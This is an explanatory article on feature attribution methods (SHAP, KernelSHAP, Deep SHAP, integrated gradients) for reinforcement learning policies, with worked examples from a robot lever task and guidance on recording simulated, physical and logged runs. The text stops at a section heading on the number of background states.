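# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with feature attribution over simulated and real-life runs

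## What does it mean to explain a policy from its runs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback on the results. Engineers apply it to robots, traffic lights, heating systems and power grids. Training produces a policy, a function that takes in what the program observes and outputs an action. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at it why it produces one action rather than another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to find out why. Feature attribution, one of its common tools, uses recorded runs of the policy to score how much each observed quantity contributed to a decision.

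### A robot arm and a lever

A task from Remman and Lekkas's *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) illustrates the basic terms. A small robot arm must turn a lever to a target angle, which changes from one attempt to the next.

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. Everything else is the environment, including the lever and the arm's own motors. At each time step the agent receives the state, a list of 20 numbers: the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, the position of the lever's base, the distance from the gripper to that base, the lever's current angle and the target angle. Each of these numbers is a feature. The agent responds with an action, which is four numbers. Three of them set how far the joints should turn, and the sign of the fourth determines whether the gripper opens or closes. The arm moves,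 which produces a new state, and the cycle repeats until the run (or episode) ends. Strictly, the state is the full situation and the agent receives only an observation of it, but where the two coincide, "state" can mean either.

After every step the agent also receives a reward. It is 0 if the lever stands within 0.025 radians of the target, about 1.4 degrees, and −1 otherwise. Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

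return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.98 for the lever. An arm that brings the lever to its target in 10 steps and holds it there earns a return of about −9.1, and an arm that needs 20 steps earns about −16.6. Training adjusts the policy to increase its returns. The reward contains nothing about joints, grips or the side from which to approach the lever, so the policy has to learn how to handle these during training.

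The policy ends up in a form that people cannot read, so an engineer can inspect every weight and still not know what the arm will do or why. If the policy were a weighted sum, the engineer could look up the weight on the target angle and know its effect. But the lever policy is a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, with about 138,000 adjustable numbers in total. Every feature feeds into every neuron of the first hidden layer, and each hidden neuron outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The effect of the lever angle on a joint therefore depends on which neurons the other 19 features have switched on at that moment.

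### What a feature attribution tells

An attribution uses a policy's inputs and outputs, not its weights. It takes one recorded state, the explained state, and divides the policy's action there among the features. Suppose the policy turns a joint by 0.08 in some state, while its average over the recorded runs is 0.02. The attribution divides the difference of 0.06, and might assign 0.05 to the target angle, 0.03 to the lever's present angle and −0.02 to all the other features together. The usual rule for the division is the Shapley value from game theory, which assigns each feature its average added contribution over all subsets of the other features. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate it.

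*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: the policy as a whole, a sequence of steps, or a single action. Feature attribution falls in the last group, where 54 works score the inputs, 13 of them with SHAP, and 31 describe what should follow from the action, such as the next state or the expected reward. Most work on whole policies tries to produce a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, either by learning it directly or by imitating the network. Only 13 works explain sequences. Explaining actions one at a time can miss patterns across them. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10% of all requests, where each choice of the song may be fine and only the repetition needs explaining.

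An attribution also doesn't show that a decision was right. The scores are calculated the same way for good and bad actions. If the arm pushes the lever past its target, the scores for that step still add up, and the lever angle and target angle may well score highest, just as they would in a successful run. Remman and Lekkas found it hard to interpret their own scores in any way that would raise or lower trust in the policy. One reason they suggest is that people usually want to know why the agent did A rather than B, and the scores concern only A.

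Attribution scores can be a poor basis for predicting what a policy would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and several related methods may do no better than random guessing at such inferences when the model is as flexible as a neural network. The theorem does not make every attribution useless. They advise settling on a concrete question first, then perhaps running the model many times on altered inputs.

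Third, the scores don't show the purpose of the action. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. With maps of the screen regions that most influenced the next action, people were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 28.7%, with a verbal description of the next action, but reached 53% with video clips of the agent in similar situations. The problem seems to be explaining only the next action, more than using attribution in particular. Participants also had to interpret highlighted pixels, and might have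 done better with a list of named features such as "target angle".

### Action, return and prediction

So far, the explanations have covered the agent's actions. Feature attribution can also measure how much a feature contributes to the return the agent obtains, or to a prediction of that return. All three can be explained for the lever agent, because its training method uses a second network, the critic, which estimates the return. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses a small example to show that the three attributions can differ.

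A driverless vehicle passes two junctions on the way to its destination, each with a road sign showing an arrow and a distance. The vehicle follows the arrow and ignores the distance, and without the arrow it would turn at random. It loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length, but the wrong turn at the second leads off the map.

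| What the score explains | First junction, arrow | First junction, distance | Second junction, arrow | Second junction, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (probability of the turn taken) | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Return obtained | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow determines the action but doesn't affect the return, because either turn would have worked equally well. At the second, the arrow adds 5 points to the return, because a random turn would bring 4 on average instead of 9. The distance doesn't influence the vehicle, but it still gets a share of the prediction, because an observer who sees a sign reading 10 miles can expect a return slightly below average. The arrow gets the same share only because, on this route, the far sign happens to point right and the near one left.

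Confusing the targets leads to mistakes. In noughts and crosses between two perfect players, every game is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square gets a prediction score of zero. An engineer who read those scores as reasons for the agent's moves would conclude that the board did not affect them. The scores for the return obtained are highest on the opponent's two marks in a row, which the agent has to block. Beechey and colleagues point to several earlier studies that applied SHAP to the predicted return, and they warn against reading such results as explanations of behaviour.

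### Simulators and the sim-to-real gap

At the start of training, a policy acts more or less at random, and it needs many runs to improve. On a real machine, each run takes time and supervision, and some would cause damage. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators are safe and cheap, that experiments in them are repeatable, and that modern ones can run thousands of robots at once. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, likewise attribute the reliance on simulators to scarce real data and the unacceptable consequences of harmful actions. The lever policy was trained on 1,800 runs in two simulators and none on the physical arm.

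No simulator copies the world exactly. Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as the difference between its scores in the two places:

gap(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

Here ψ can be any measure of performance, such as the return, as long as it is the same on both sides. They trace the difference to four elements of the task: observation, action, transition and reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same four.

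Observations can differ between simulated and real runs because a simulator can supply the complete and exact state, while real sensor readings may be noisy, late, coarse or missing. On the lever rig, Remman and Lekkas measured the position of the lever's base by hand and entered it as a constant, although it had varied from run to run in the simulators.

Most simulators carry out an action instantly, and the action often comes from a simplified set of options. But a real motor responds after a delay, and Liu and colleagues add that it may carry out the command too strongly or too weakly.

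The transition gap means that the same action in the same state leads to a different new state in the simulator than in the real world. Friction and contact are common causes. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real surfaces deform, stick and slip, while simulators use simplified contact models to keep the computation fast. A policy may learn to exploit the resulting errors, and so do well in the simulator for reasons that don't apply in the real world.

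The reward gap arises because designers write the reward for the simulator and can miss cases that occur only in the real task. The lever reward, for example, does not penalize collisions. Delayed or inexact actions also change the reward that follows them.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between the simulator and the real environment from the difference in performance it causes, and they note that a robust policy can perform well in both despite the mismatch. This matters for explaining the policy, because equal scores in the simulator and on the machine do not guarantee that the policy went through the same states.

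### One policy, two sets of records

When an engineer copies a policy from the simulator to the machine, the same 20 inputs still produce the same four outputs, but the visited-state distribution, or how often each state occurs during runs, changes. Attributions depend on this distribution because both the state being explained and the background data come from recorded runs. The background data are recorded states whose values replace those of features that the calculation treats as absent.

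The road signs show how much the second point can matter. The prediction scores in the table use an average return of 8.5, because the vehicle visits both junctions equally often. If half of all trips began at the second junction, the vehicle would visit it twice as often as the first. The average would rise to about 8.67, and each feature's score at the first junction would move from −0.25 to −0.33. This change would come only from the different mix of recorded states, as the vehicle, the sign and the prediction of 8 would stay the same.

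Simulated and real runs can differ in which situations occur, as well as in how often each occurs. In three of its five test runs, the real arm first pushed the lever too far, which the simulated arm did not do in its test runs. An engineer who wants to know what drove the policy in those moments needs records of them, which the simulated test runs don't contain.

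## How are recorded runs turned into attributions?

Once an engineer has recorded the runs that supply the states to be explained and the background data, the robot doesn't have to move again. All that remains is to feed altered copies of the recorded states to the policy and record its outputs.

The split between background states and states to explain varies. Remman and Lekkas took the states from four of the physical arm's five test runs as background and explained every step of the fifth. ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial*, written for an electricity market simulator, pools the states from a power plant's training runs and randomly assigns 85% to the background and 15% to be explained. The plant's policy turns 38 features, mostly forecasts and past prices, into two bid prices.

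The random split is convenient but has two drawbacks. Neighbouring hours of the same run can end up on opposite sides of the split, so the background resembles the explained states more than a fresh run would. The pool also includes states from the first three training runs, when the plant bid at random. The scores therefore compare each bid with the trained policy's average bid over a background that can include states the policy might never reach by itself.

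### The Shapley value

Let v(S) be the policy's average output when it "knows" only the features in a subset S. If there are n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. So φᵢ is the average change that i makes over all possible orders. With the lever policy's 20 features, the empty subset has a weight of 1/20, and any particular subset of 10 features has a weight of about 1 in 1.85 million.

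The lever policy needs all 20 numbers to produce an action, so leaving features out takes some trick. The usual one is to keep the present features at their values in the explained state x and copy the absent ones from a background state b. Repeating this for every background state and averaging gives

v(S) = average over b of π(x_S, b_rest)

where π is the policy. This is marginal attribution, which ignores any dependence between the present and absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

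The main argument for Shapley values is that no other way of dividing the output meets four conditions at once. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, list them as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. In plain words:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the action minus the average action over the background.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
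- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two functions, a feature's score is the sum of its scores for each.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, derives the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every subset.

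These results determine how to divide the output once v is fixed, but not how to choose v. Scores computed with any other background would also meet all four conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy sets a single motor command a from two features. The angle error e is the distance the lever still has to travel, and the contact signal c is 1 when the gripper touches the lever and 0 otherwise:

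a = 0.6e + 0.4ec

The policy responds to the error, and more strongly when there is contact. The explained state is (e, c) = (1, 1), where the command is 1.0. The background is two states from simulated runs, (0, 0) and (0.5, 1).

| Features present | States fed to the policy | Commands | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) and (0.5, 1) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| e | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.8 |
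| c | (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| both | (1, 1) twice | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 |

There are only two orders in which to add the features. If e comes first, it raises the average command from 0.25 to 0.8, a change of 0.55, and c then adds 0.20. If c comes first, it adds nothing, and e then adds 0.75. Averaging the two orders gives

φ_e = (0.55 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.65
φ_c = (0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.10

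The scores add up to 0.75, which is the command of 1.0 minus the background average of 0.25.

Contact scores only 0.10, although losing contact in this state would lower the command by 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.6. One of the two background states already has contact, so replacing c changes the command only half the time, and the average effect is 0.20. The Shapley value halves this again because contact matters only in combination with an error, so the two features share the credit. A background recorded on a physical arm could give different scores for the same command.

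Even the sign of a feature's score can mislead. A positive score means that the feature raised the output on average over the orders in which features are added, but removing it from the full set may still raise the output. In one of their user studies, Lundberg and Lee asked people to explain an invented sickness score, which was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is +1, and people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with competing methods. Yet curing either symptom would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

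### KernelSHAP

Two features have four subsets, but the lever policy's 20 features have 1,048,576, and each one has to be combined with every background state. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the Shapley values from a small fraction of the subsets. It treats the policy as a black box and works as follows:

1. Sample some subsets of features. Write each as a list z of ones and zeros, with a one for every present feature.
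2. For each subset, build complete states by taking the present features from the explained state and the absent ones from the background data.
3. Feed these states to the policy and average its outputs, which gives an estimate of v for the subset.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ to the estimates by weighted least squares. The fitted coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the scores.

The fourth step recovers Shapley values only with the right weights. A subset with s of the n features needs the weight

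w(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset, which forces the model to match the policy exactly at both ends. In between, very small and very large subsets count most. With 20 features, a subset containing a single feature has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a subset containing 10.

In the worked example, the two one-feature subsets have equal weights. Matching the ends fixes φ₀ at 0.25 and requires the two scores to add up to 0.75. The fit then has to minimize

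(0.55 − φ_e)² + (0 − φ_c)²

and the solution is again 0.65 and 0.10. The linear model isn't exact, though. It predicts a command of 0.90 with only e present, where the true average is 0.80, and 0.35 with only c present, where it is 0.25. No linear model could match all four subsets, because the effect of contact depends on the error.

By default, KernelExplainer in the widely used Python library for SHAP evaluates 2,048 subsets plus two for each feature, according to its documentation. This makes 2,088 for the lever policy, or about 0.2% of all subsets. According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP includes every subset of a given size where this limit allows and samples at random from the other sizes. For the lever, it can include all 420 subsets with one, two, 18 or 19 features, and it samples the other 1,668 at random from the sizes in between. With 100 background states, explaining one time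 step then takes 208,800 calls to the policy, although each call returns all four actions at once.

Because the subsets are sampled at random, two calculations on the same state can give slightly different scores. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the estimates approach the true Shapley values as the number of sampled subsets approaches the total. Other ways to improve the estimates take less computation. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), the most effective known improvement to KernelSHAP's sampling is to draw subsets in pairs, each with its complement. The PolySHAP method replaces the linear model with a polynomial and gets more accurate scores.

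A default setting in SHAP can affect attributions more than sampling noise does. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026), KernelExplainer keeps only the 10 strongest features for each output and scores the rest as zero unless the user changes the setting. The ASSUME tutorial installs a later version and keeps the default, so at least 28 of the plant's 38 features score zero for each bid in every explained state. Someone reading the resulting plot could easily conclude that the policy ignores these features.

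KernelSHAP also computes each state's scores from scratch, which is slow for long runs. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train a second neural network to output the scores for any state the policy visits. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network would return exact Shapley values if trained perfectly. In practice the scores are approximate, but the trained network needs only one pass per state and can keep training as the policy changes.

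### Deep SHAP

Faster methods are available when the policy is a neural network and the engineer has access to its weights. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, builds on the older DeepLIFT. It takes one background state at a time and runs both that state and the explained state through the network. For each neuron, it divides the difference in output between the two states by the difference in input. It then works backwards from the action to the features, multiplying these ratios and the connection weights along each path and adding up the results where paths meet, which gives each feature a multiplier. The feature's score is its multiplier times the difference between its explained and background values.

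The last step is to average the scores over all background states. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) points out that SHAP values can always be broken down into such an average. In the worked example, the exact scores against the background state (0, 0) alone are 0.8 for e and 0.2 for c, and against (0.5, 1) alone they are 0.5 and 0. The averages are 0.65 and 0.10, as before. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background states, and the documentation of SHAP's DeepExplainer recommends using 100 or 1,000 of them rather than a whole training set.

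Deep SHAP is faster because it handles each neuron separately, but this is also why its scores are only approximate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Deep SHAP can do so too, as a simple pair of networks shows. For inputs that are not negative, these two formulas always give the same result:

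A: max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
B: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

Both networks output 1 for the explained input (3, 1) and 0 for the background (0, 0). Network A has a single neuron. Its input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2, and the scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for x₂. These are also the exact Shapley values. In network B, x₁ first passes through a separate neuron with a ratio of 2/3, and the second neuron has a ratio of 1, giving scores of 2 and −1. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error in B's scores. KernelSHAP uses only the outputs and would treat A and B alike.

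### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, also needs access to the network, but it doesn't depend on how the network is built. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient at the explained state is a poor score by itself. If a large error has already pushed a motor command to its maximum, a slightly larger error doesn't change the command, so the gradient is zero even though the error caused the command.

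The solution is to add up gradients along the way from a baseline state x′ to the explained state x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the policy's output, and α marks the position on a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the explained state (α = 1). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over points on this line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct value, F(x) − F(x′). They recommend checking this sum and using more points if it is too far off.

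For the worked example with the baseline (0, 0), both features equal α along the line. The gradient is 0.6 + 0.4α for e and 0.4α for c, and averaging these along the line gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. They add up to 1.0 instead of 0.75. The scores differ from the KernelSHAP scores entirely because the command is compared with a different reference. Integrated gradients explains why the command differs from the one at a single fixed baseline, while KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP normally explain why it differs from the average over recorded states. The line also passes through states such as (0.5, 0.5), although a contact signal can only be 0 or 1.

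A good baseline can be hard to find for a robot. For image recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image because it contains no objects, but a joint angle of zero is a posture like any other. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used zero as the baseline for all 64 features when applying integrated gradients to a simulated four-legged robot. The formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so any feature at its baseline value scores zero. With a zero baseline on the lever task, the lever angle would score zero whenever the lever was in the middle of its range, however much the policy relied on that angle.

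Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a policy sets its speed to the lower of two limits, which are 1 and 3 in the explained state and both 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the limit of 1, because it alone determines the speed along the straight line from the baseline to the explained state. The Shapley value gives each limit half the credit, because raising either one without the other leaves the speed at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example in abstract form and call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

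Each method is justified by its own list of conditions. Integrated gradients meets several that Shapley values also meet, including efficiency, which its inventors call completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients met its list, and they give four lists that only it meets. In practice, the methods can disagree widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). An attribution is hard to interpret without knowing which method and which background or baseline produced it.

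### From single scores to a ranking

A 50-step lever run produces 4,000 scores, one for each combination of step, feature and action. An engineer has to combine these scores to determine which features matter overall.

The raw scores shouldn't be averaged, because positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose the worked example has a second explained state, (−1, 1), where the lever has to move the other way and the command is −1.0. Suppose also that the policy controls a second motor, whose speed in degrees per second is b = 48ec − 32e. The background stays the same.

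| | e for command a | c for command a | e for speed b | c for speed b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in state (1, 1) | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 | 12 |
| Score in state (−1, 1) | −1.15 | −0.10 | −8 | −12 |
| Mean score | −0.25 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4 | 12 |
| Mean absolute score divided by the action's spread | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The mean scores for contact are zero, although it affects both motors in both states. The usual remedy is to drop the signs before averaging. Engelhardt and colleagues define the importance of feature j for action a over N explained states as

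FI(j, a) = (1/N) × Σ |φ(j, a)|

The next problem is that different actions can have different units or ranges. Averaging the mean absolute scores over the two motors would give 2.45 for the error and 6.05 for contact, but only because the second motor's numbers are larger. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore divide by the standard deviation σ(a) of each action, a measure of its spread, before they average over the A actions:

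FI(j) = (1/A) × Σ FI(j, a) / σ(a)

The standard deviation is 1 for the first motor and 16 for the second. After the division, the error averages about 0.58 and contact about 0.43, which reverses the ranking. The result no longer depends on whether the speed is in degrees or radians. But the formula treats all actions as equally important, so a motor that barely moves during the recorded runs counts as much as one that does most of the moving.

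The table also shows a score of 0 for the error on the second motor in state (1, 1), although the policy uses the error there. Adding the error first lowers the average speed by 12, and adding it after contact raises the speed by 12. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so a strong effect that depends on another feature can disappear from the scores even before they are averaged over states.

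Yu and colleagues instead summed the absolute scores over all actions at each time step, subtracted the average over all features and steps, and set negative results to zero. They then added up what remained over the run and calculated each feature type's share of the total. Four of the nine types, including joint positions and the direction of gravity, together made up around 80%. The cut-off makes these shares more uneven than the raw scores, so the order of the features is more informative here than the percentages. For example, if four features scored 3, 1, 1 and 1 at every step, the average would be 1.5, and the first feature would have half of the raw total but 100% after the cut-off.

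### Reading scores over a run

A ranking doesn't show when each feature mattered, so many engineers also plot the scores against time. Remman and Lekkas drew one plot for each of the lever arm's four actions, with time steps on the horizontal axis. At each step, red bands show the features that pushed the action up, blue bands show those that pushed it down, and the height of each band is the size of the score. The total height of the red bands minus that of the blue bands equals the action minus its background average.

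Engelhardt and colleagues warn that a sudden change in a band doesn't necessarily mean the feature's importance has changed. Their example is Swimmer, a simulated robot that swims by turning two joints. The sideways velocity of its front tip had a large positive score for the first joint until about step 10, then a large negative one until about step 25. The swimming motion goes back and forth, so the action jumped from one extreme to the other, and the score jumped with it. In their reading, the velocity contributed strongly throughout, always in the same direction as the action.

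This happens because of the efficiency condition, which requires the scores to add up to the action minus a fixed average. When the action jumps, the sum of the scores must change by the same amount. In the example with two motors, suppose the state changes from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) in one step. The first command falls from 1.0 to −1.0, a drop of 2.0. The score for the error drops by 1.80 and the score for contact by 0.20, which add up to the whole change. The contact score switches from positive to negative, although neither the contact signal nor the policy's formula has changed.

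A simple precaution is to plot the action above the scores, as Engelhardt and colleagues do. If a score and the action jump together, the engineer can compare each feature's share of the absolute scores before and after. In the example, the error's share for the first command rises from 87% to 92%, a small change compared with the drop in its score. If the scores shift while the action stays constant, a change in the action can't be the cause, and the policy may well have begun to rely on different features.

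Comparing features' scores at the same step also helps, because they all explain the same action. Yu and colleagues found that the direction of gravity was the most important type of feature while their robot was rolling over to get up, and that joint positions were the most important once it was standing. During trotting, the most important type alternated between joint positions and the body's velocity within each stride. Such comparisons seem more informative than a jump in a single score, although the zero baseline may contribute to the alternation, since a feature's score is zero whenever its value is zero.

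Finally, the scores explain the network's numerical output, which doesn't always match what the machine does. For example, the lever arm's gripper responds only to the sign of the fourth output. A score of 0.5 makes no difference to the gripper if the output would have been positive anyway, but a score of 0.02 can change whether it lets go of the lever if the output is close to zero. To find the features behind a particular opening or closing, an engineer has to check both the height of the bands and how close the output was to zero.

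## What can be recorded from each source, and how many runs are enough?

An engineer can record runs in a simulator or on the physical machine, or take them from an operating log, which is the history that a plant or vehicle stores during normal use. KernelSHAP works with states from all three, and the resulting plots look alike, but the sources differ in accuracy, quantity and how much the engineer can control.

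| | Simulator | Physical machine | Operating log |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Exact, including quantities no sensor measures | Sensor readings and estimates based on them | Sensor readings, often chosen for other purposes |
| Noise | Only what the engineer adds | Always present, often correlated over time | Always present, with drift over months |
| Missing values | None | Occasional | Common |
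| Typical amount | Millions of steps | Tens to thousands of runs | Months or years |
| Reset to a chosen state | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Repeat a run | Exactly, in some simulators | Approximately | No |
| Intervene | On any quantity | Within safe limits | No |

### Simulators, machines and logs

Simulators produce data fastest. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators that run many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. The fastest computed about 11 million steps per second across 131,072 copies of a robot arm on a single desktop graphics card.

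A simulated run may not repeat exactly, even with fixed random seeds and identical starting positions. Zhang and colleagues tested this in seven simulators by rolling a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes. In Genesis and MJX, the cubes always ended up in the same places. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, repeated experiments matched, but parallel copies within one experiment differed by more than 4 cm per cube on average, about twice the width of a cube. The other three gave different results from one experiment to the next. The likely cause is that parallel processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and collisions magnify the differences. An engineer who reruns an episode with one sensor altered therefore needs to know how much the episode varies when nothing is altered.

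Simulated resets can also distort the background. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator can place objects at precise positions with preset velocities, which is impossible on the real machine. If the background includes the steps right after such resets, the scores partly reflect how the policy's action differs from its actions in states that never occur in use.

According to Aljalbout and colleagues, sensor noise on a physical machine often depends on the state and is correlated over time. If the reading at one step is too high, the next one probably will be too, so averaging neighbouring steps removes less of the error than it would if the noise were independent. Manufacturers also build filters and limits, which users often cannot access, into the motor controllers, so the motor may not do what the policy commanded.

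An operator can start physical runs from nearly the same state, though never exactly the same one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the operator saw the current camera image laid over an image of the desired scene and moved the objects until the two matched. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings of industrial robots, required pairs of runs that differed only in a fault, such as a collision. The robot repeated each normal run three to five times with the fault introduced at a fixed moment, and the researchers kept the repetition that best matched the normal run up to that moment.

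Physical runs of learned policies are usually scarce. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Among the 39 that gave the number of real trials per task or condition, the median was 15. Automation can make more runs possible. *AutoEval* (2025) uses a learned policy to put the objects back after each trial and a classifier to judge success. It calls a human only when a reset fails or the robot has a problem. According to the survey, the system completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with three interventions.

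Operating logs can be much longer. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than two years of readings from a water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada, which recorded 480 channels once per second. The first experiments used one week of this data, about 350,000 steps, and kept 142 channels after removing those that were constant or consistently missing.

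Attribution can miss the importance of a channel that stays constant throughout the log. If a valve stayed open all week, its background value equals its value in every explained state, so its score is zero even if the policy would react strongly to the valve closing. A longer log may include such a change, but it also mixes data from different conditions. Coblin and colleagues report that the plant's behaviour varies over time partly because of rainfall, temperature, filter condition and sensor drift.

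*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that historical plant data come from whichever control policy was running at the time. An engineer can feed the recorded states to a new policy and calculate attributions, but how often each state occurs depends on the old policy. If the old policy let a tank run nearly empty every night and the new one keeps it half full, the background will contain many states in which the tank is nearly empty, which the new policy would never produce. A log of the new policy's own operation avoids this problem.

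Logs can also include variables that the deployed policy doesn't receive at run time. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) deals with this case. These variables may help an engineer understand what happened in a run, but they don't belong in the attribution, because the policy can't have used them.

### What to record

The most important thing to record is the exact input the policy received, after all filtering and scaling. Suppose the control software subtracts 200 from a pressure reading, divides by 50 and limits the result to the range from −2 to 2. Readings of 320 and 400 both become 2, so the policy receives the same input for either. An engineer who saved only the raw readings has to repeat these steps exactly. If they skip them, the policy receives 320 instead of 2, and the scores are meaningless. Some training software keeps updating the scaling constants, so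 the engineer should save them with the network's weights.

The engineer can catch most of these errors with a quick test that feeds the saved inputs to the policy again and compares its outputs with the saved actions. If the policy samples its actions from a distribution, the engineer must also have saved that distribution. If the policy has a memory, the engineer must also have saved the memory's contents at each step.

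Timing can also cause errors, because a simulator or machine that keeps running while the policy calculates will change state between the observation and the action. *GzDRL* (2026), which adapts the Gazebo robot simulator to reinforcement learning, includes tests over 100 trials that measure the delay of the observations and the number of physics steps that pass before the action takes effect. The record should pair each action with the input that produced it, even if newer readings had arrived by the time the motor moved. The command that the motor received after any safety limits is also worth saving, since it may differ from the policy's output.

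The record of a simulated run should include the simulator's settings. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that one simulator may offer several physics solvers that make different contact errors, and recommends reporting the solver along with the simulator's name.

The background and the explained states should come from different runs, which the random split in the ASSUME tutorial does not ensure. Even separate runs may not be independent, because robot trials can share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation (*Physical AI*, 2026). In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts with the scene as the previous one left it. An engineer should then keep all the jobs from a run on the same side of the split.

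A continuous log has no separate runs, so the engineer has to divide it into long blocks. Coblin and colleagues split their log into five consecutive blocks and left out one block at a time when they built models of the plant. The same division would work for attributions.

Failed runs should be recorded too. In *A Careful Examination*, which covers robots trained on human demonstrations, evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each real run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. Other people rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs and found a 2.31% discrepancy in the recorded successes.

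The same study shows how failures can affect a background. In 89 of 200 runs of one simulated task, the robot stayed in its starting pose until time ran out. An engineer who kept only the successful runs could not investigate why, but pooling the steps from all the runs would fill much of the background with copies of that pose.

Failures that end a run early have the opposite effect. If five runs last 1,000 steps and five end in a fall after 50, the short runs supply only 250 of the 5,250 states, less than 5%. If engineers save the outcome of every run, they can decide how much weight to give failures and compare the scores before a fall with those from normal operation.

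### How many background states?

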